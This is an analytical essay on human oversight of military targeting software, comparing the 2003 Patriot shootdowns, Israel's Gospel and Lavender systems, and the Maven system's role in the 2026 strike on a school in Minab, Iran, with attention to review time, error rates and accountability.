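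Testing people continuously is harder than testing software. A headquarters could plant one wrong recommendation a day during normal work and have results on 100 errors in a little over three months. Officers wouldn't know which recommendation was planted, so they would behave much as usual. But the false recommendation would be inside a live targeting system, and if an officer approved it, a safeguard would have to stop it before it reached a weapon. That safeguard would have to work every time, even when the person who planted the error was absent. For lethal tasks, it is probably wiser to plant the errors in regular exercises on a separate copy of the system, even though officers will be somewhat more alert there than on an ordinary night shift.

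## What military operations have shown

After a real operation, investigators have to work out which of the software's outputs were wrong, what the people who accepted them could see, and how long they had to check them. The record is most settled for the Patriot, an American air-defence system whose crews shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza and the American use of the Maven Smart System against Iran are more recent, and much of what is publicly known about them comes from anonymous sources.

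### Patriot batteries in Iraq

A Patriot battery tracks objects in the air with radar, and its computers classify each one. The crew sees these classifications as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. The battery also sends approaching aircraft a coded challenge, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer.

The coalition deployed about 60 Patriot batteries in the war to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, though crews could defend their batteries against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

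On 22 March 2003 a Patriot crew detected a British Tornado bomber returning from a mission over Baghdad. According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), the crew had 60 seconds to decide whether the approaching dot was a friendly bomber or an Iraqi missile. They fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. US Central Command blamed a faulty IFF transponder on the Tornado. Aerospace Daily & Defense Report reported that the command's investigators concluded the crew "fired in perceived self-defense in accordance with existing procedures and rules of engagement". So the crew had engagement authority, and their command found that they had used it properly.

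Another Patriot engagement brought down a US Navy Hornet fighter and raised the number of dead aircrew to three. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed all three incidents. One of the two lost aircraft had appeared to be an attacking anti-radiation missile and the other a ballistic missile. The Tornado was presumably the one that looked like an anti-radiation missile, since the batteries had a self-defence role only against that threat.

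The Board didn't settle on a single cause. It found that the IFF mode in use had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The batteries were also short of information from elsewhere. The communication links and the means of matching one sensor's tracks with another's were missing, although people tended to assume that Patriots, warships and radar aircraft routinely shared what they were tracking. A battery could be "very much alone", with its battalion headquarters as its closest contact and sometimes only a weak link to that. With a better network, the crew might have learned that the dot was a Tornado, but they wouldn't have had any more authority.

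The Board also found that the Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The Board thought this design would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but in this war the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

How far a crew should trust an icon depends heavily on how many real missiles there are. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000. They engaged only nine real missiles, however, so two of the 11 targets in the Board's account, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, the share would have been about 0.2%, and a crew that always trusted the icon would rarely have been wrong.

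John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot crews for the Army, also put much of the blame on training. He thought the Army had drilled crews in routines without giving them the expertise to notice when the automation was wrong.

After the losses, the military barred Patriot crews from using fully automatic mode and told pilots to switch to a more reliable, unencrypted IFF signal, according to the Trench Art blog article *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16*. The Board asked for more operator control over the system's major actions, supported by new software, displays and training. It also wanted safe return corridors, flight paths reserved for friendly aircraft.

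The corridors and the IFF repairs look more useful than the ban on automatic mode for a case like the Tornado's. The ban requires a person to decide whether to fire, but by Central Command's account people had made that decision anyway. They lacked a good reason to doubt what the screen showed, and an aircraft flying down a known corridor would have given them one.

Another option was to limit the crews' authority to fire. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the coalition controlled the skies, so almost any aircraft over Iraq was American or British. If the Patriot couldn't tell a missile from an aircraft, he said, its crews needed much more restrictive rules of engagement. A simple ban on shooting at aircraft wouldn't have saved the Tornado, because the crew thought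 they were shooting at a missile. The rule would have had to restrict self-defence too, perhaps by requiring a second source to confirm the threat. With a minute to decide and a weak radio link, that restriction could have led to a crew's death if the missile was real.

Even this case is incompletely documented. The Board's full report is classified, and the Board concedes in its published summary that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes. In an MIT thesis on the Tornado, McCarthy looked for weaknesses in the whole arrangement of controls around the battery, which seems a better approach than blaming either a bad transponder or a bad decision. The summary also doesn't specify how much of the Hornet engagement was automatic, so readers can't tell from it whether the crew was in the loop or on the loop.

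### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's Gospel and Lavender are probably the best-known targeting software, but much less evidence is available about them. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET study by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), groups them with Ukraine's Delta as systems that gather and sort intelligence from many sources to support military decisions, usually about targets. The study relies on journalists and researchers for this, and notes that the systems differ substantially.

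The fullest public account of the two systems comes from +972 Magazine, an outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. It started a debate, mostly about how long officers spent reviewing a nomination and how often the software was wrong. The Israeli military denies that the systems select targets.

The denial and the criticism could both be correct. Suppose the software lists 100 people and an officer approves 97 of them after a glance at each. Under the American definition in Directive 3000.09, the officer would still have selected all 97, so a spokesman using that definition could truthfully say the software selected nobody. He would be talking about formal authority, while the critics are worried about real authority.

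An independent reviewer with full access could settle much of this. The logs should show when an officer opened each file and when the officer approved it. The reviewer would also need the evidence that was on the screen at the time and a sample of the nominations officers rejected.

Review time is easy to misread. A very short approval can look careless even when another analyst spent an hour on the file first and the officer was only the last of several checks. A file may also stay open for 20 minutes because the officer is on the phone. Anyone assessing the review would have to add up the time everyone spent on a nomination and see what they changed.

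Error rates are harder to measure. If a reviewer checked 100 nominations and found 10 wrong, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. The measured rate also depends on who counts as a legitimate target. A rule that includes a policeman or a man who once stored weapons for a cousin will produce fewer "errors" than a strict one. Records made after a strike can also understate the error rate. Suppose 15 of 100 people on a list were civilians, and the military recorded 10 of those 15 as fighters because nobody investigated them. Its files would show an error rate of 5% when the real one was 15%.

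Journalists and human rights investigators can establish who died, where, and often which weapon killed them, but usually not whether the software nominated a particular target or what the approving officer saw. Without that information, a count of dead civilians is evidence about the campaign as a whole, including its rules on acceptable harm, and investigators can't use it to separate the effect of the software from that of the rules.

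### Doing the work of 2,000 people with 20

The Maven Smart System is the American equivalent. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried it in August 2020, in a test that went rather badly. Maven's main selling point is that by 2022 the corps needed only 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025.

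The drop from 2,000 people to 20 is impressive, but Maven wasn't the only change. The corps also got nearly two decades of better computers and communications, and the 2,000 people in 2003 were fighting a war. Headcounts also don't measure how many bad targets each group let through. If both groups handled 1,000 targets a day, the first would have two people for every target and the second would have one person for every 50. Software may well do most of the work of the other 1,980 people, but some of them would have noticed things outside their jobs, and a headcount doesn't show whether anything has replaced that.

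In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reported that General Michael Kurilla, who ran Central Command until 2025, said his headquarters had built a system that could strike more than a thousand targets every 24 hours. His successor, Admiral Brad Cooper, used the system in Operation Epic Fury, the air and missile campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) cited senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Lyngaas's sources said tools such as Anthropic's Claude had flagged potential targets for commanders.

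On 11 March Cooper wrote on X that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", and added that AI could reduce work that used to take hours or days to seconds. Defense Secretary Hegseth later told a Senate committee that humans make the decisions and AI isn't making lethal ones. Both statements concern who has the right to decide, and there is no evidence against them. Neither addresses how long a person spent on each decision. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which would be far too fast for one officer but manageable for 50. The Pentagon hasn't published how many officers could approve strikes.

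One official told CNN that, under Directive 3000.09, the department maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", though the directive doesn't contain that phrase.

The rate of strikes also doesn't measure how quickly officers reviewed the targets. Planners choose many of the targets for the opening day of a war in advance, so officers might have had weeks to study the buildings that missiles hit in the first hour, including a school.

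### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the campaign, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. The IRGC navy still used other buildings on the block, which Just Security describes as lawful targets.

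Officials' explanation of the school strike has changed over time. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* recounted a March New York Times report that military investigators would probably blame outdated targeting information. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the early findings pointed to an American strike. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former military officials blamed the stale data that people had fed into Maven. When Hegseth testified in the spring, it was unclear whether AI had played any part in the error.

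In the latest findings, Pentagon investigators concluded that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on AI all contributed to the strike on an Iranian school, according to a Bloomberg investigation described in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* opens with the stronger claim that over-reliance on AI was behind the tragedy, but the details it gives from Bloomberg support the weaker claim that it was one of several contributing factors.

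According to those details, the error long predated the war. The main American intelligence database listed the whole site as an IRGC facility. By 2017, builders had finished walls and entrances that separated the school from the base, and a commercial satellite image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019, some American analysts noticed the changes and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The main database still had the old entry when planners loaded the site into Maven with other possible targets, and Maven included it in its recommendations for the first day.

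Anyone who looked at a recent photograph would have had a reason to object. The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old imagery that didn't show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the commercial image from 2018, since seven-year-old imagery would date from about 2019. Perhaps the officials had a poorer image, or one older than its labeled date. The published accounts don't resolve the discrepancy.

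Officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag intelligence that was out of date or inconsistent. Nobody has explained why. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since changed the software to recheck the intelligence behind a target and point out inconsistencies. If the staff did think Maven was already doing this, their over-reliance was an error of omission, which the aircraft experiments couldn't measure.

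A CNN report from July gives a different account. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts telling users to recheck old intelligence, but that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true if the alerts were in one program and staff were relying on another, or if alerts about old data were so common that staff had stopped reading them. They suggest different remedies, because better alerts would help staff who wrongly believed that a check existed but would not stop officials from ignoring them.

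Fewer people were also available to catch the mistake. Hegseth had cut about 90% of the Pentagon staff who worked on reducing civilian harm, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No specialist in civilian harm reviewed the Minab site before the attack. The rules didn't require a review, but officials thought one could have reduced the risk.

A fact-finding mission for the UN Human Rights Council reached a harsher conclusion in September. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said that the United States had been aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly, which would make the strike a war crime. The mission also said that the Americans had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, which doesn't appear in the accounts from Bloomberg's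 sources. Such intelligence could leave less time to check the target than an old database entry would, because a commander may leave within the hour. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

None of this establishes that a program decided to attack a school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) makes this point about the available reporting, and it still looks right. The investigators' reported finding is about how people used AI. That account came from anonymous officials, and in October the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing.

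### How the cases differ

| | Patriot and the Tornado | Gospel and Lavender | Maven and Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had the right to decide | The battery's crew, under rules of engagement | Officers, by the Israeli military's account | Commanders at Central Command |
| What the software supplied | A classification of the approaching object | Support for choosing targets | A recommended target, based on an old database entry |
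| How long people had | About 60 seconds | Disputed | Unpublished; planners chose the target before the war, in a hurry |
| What is well documented | Who fired, the rules in force, the weakness of IFF | That the military adopted the systems | That the site was a school, and that American forces probably hit it |
| What is disputed or unknown | How much each failure contributed | Review times, error rates, which strikes began with the software | Who saw which warnings, and how much reliance on AI mattered |

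As far as anyone can tell, people kept formal authority in every case. The Patriot crew had that authority but little time or independent information. Another minute would have helped only if they could have used it to call someone who had such information.

Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's urgency had reduced the time for finalising targets before the Minab strike. The enemy was not setting the pace. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets is different from a rush under fire, especially in an operation "launched by choice". A Patriot crew has to act before an incoming missile arrives, but a commander with a list of planned targets can postpone the strike on one building until the second day.

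Extra time for the last officer in the chain might not have saved the school either. According to Semafor, people working from old information had little reason to suspect a mistake unless they compared satellite photographs from different years. An officer who spent an hour reading the file would still have read the same wrong entry. To find the mistake, she would have had to order a new picture or talk to the analysts who wrote the note in 2019. In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, her chance of learning enough to choose for herself depended mostly on whether she went outside the file.

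Connection would have helped in both American cases. The Patriot batteries lacked links to other sensors, and the note about the school was in a system that didn't feed the main database. Supporters of software like Maven can fairly say that it is meant to connect scattered records. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, some targeting experts want to go further and have software automatically compare target lists with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Even a crude check of that kind might well have caught the error at Minab.

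### Why it is hard to say what the software caused

Showing that Maven caused the strike on the school would require showing that the strike probably wouldn't have happened without it. There is reason to doubt that, because the wrong entry predated the war and large human staffs have made similar mistakes, such as NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares the Minab strike with a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and a 2021 strike that killed ten civilians after the military misidentified them.

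People made such mistakes before they used the software, but it could still lead to more of them. Suppose a slow headquarters strikes 1,000 targets and gets 10 wrong, while a faster one strikes 4,000 and gets 20 wrong. The faster one has half the error rate, 0.5% instead of 1%, but twice as many wrong strikes. For Iran, The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report of more than 3,000 targets in the first days, but nobody has published how many of those strikes hit the wrong thing, so outsiders can't work out the error rate either.

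The mistakes that become public aren't a fair sample. Reporters investigated Minab because so many children died there, while a missile that destroys an empty warehouse by mistake may never make the news. Outsiders also don't usually hear about strikes that officers called off after a program flagged a nearby clinic. The military could publish those cases, but it would have an interest in choosing the flattering ones.

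Anonymous officials also have an interest in where blame falls. An officer who approved a target may prefer to blame the software, while people who bought or built Maven may prefer to blame the data. Bloomberg reported that several former senior officers now work for Palantir. Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen sources, and these interests don't justify dismissing any particular one, but they are a reason to be careful with the word "over-reliance", which might describe one analyst's assumption or the habits of a whole headquarters.

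Investigators would learn more about this from the logs than from further interviews. For Minab, they would want to know the date of the image in the target file, whether an alert about old intelligence appeared, who dismissed it and how quickly, and how often the same people had dismissed such alerts before. If an officer closed the alert on the school in two seconds, after closing 400 others that week, the problem was too many alerts and too little time to review them. If no alert appeared, the problem was that people trusted a check that did not work.

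Only people with the right clearance can check the logs of a live targeting system. The logs are classified partly for good reason, since an enemy could learn from them how to hide. The military also controls when information is released. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck, yet more than 120 days later there was no final accounting. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and an official told CNN that the report was then delayed by the need to look further into failures that went back years, as Egypt Independent reported. By October, advisers to Hegseth were telling staff that the report would have to wait until after the midterm elections.

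A House committee has tried to use a clause in the annual defence bill to make the Pentagon hand over the final report within 30 days of its completion. The Pentagon can avoid that deadline as long as it describes the investigation as unfinished. If the public eventually gets a summary like the Patriot one, with a few pages of findings and the rest classified, that summary may still omit the alert log.
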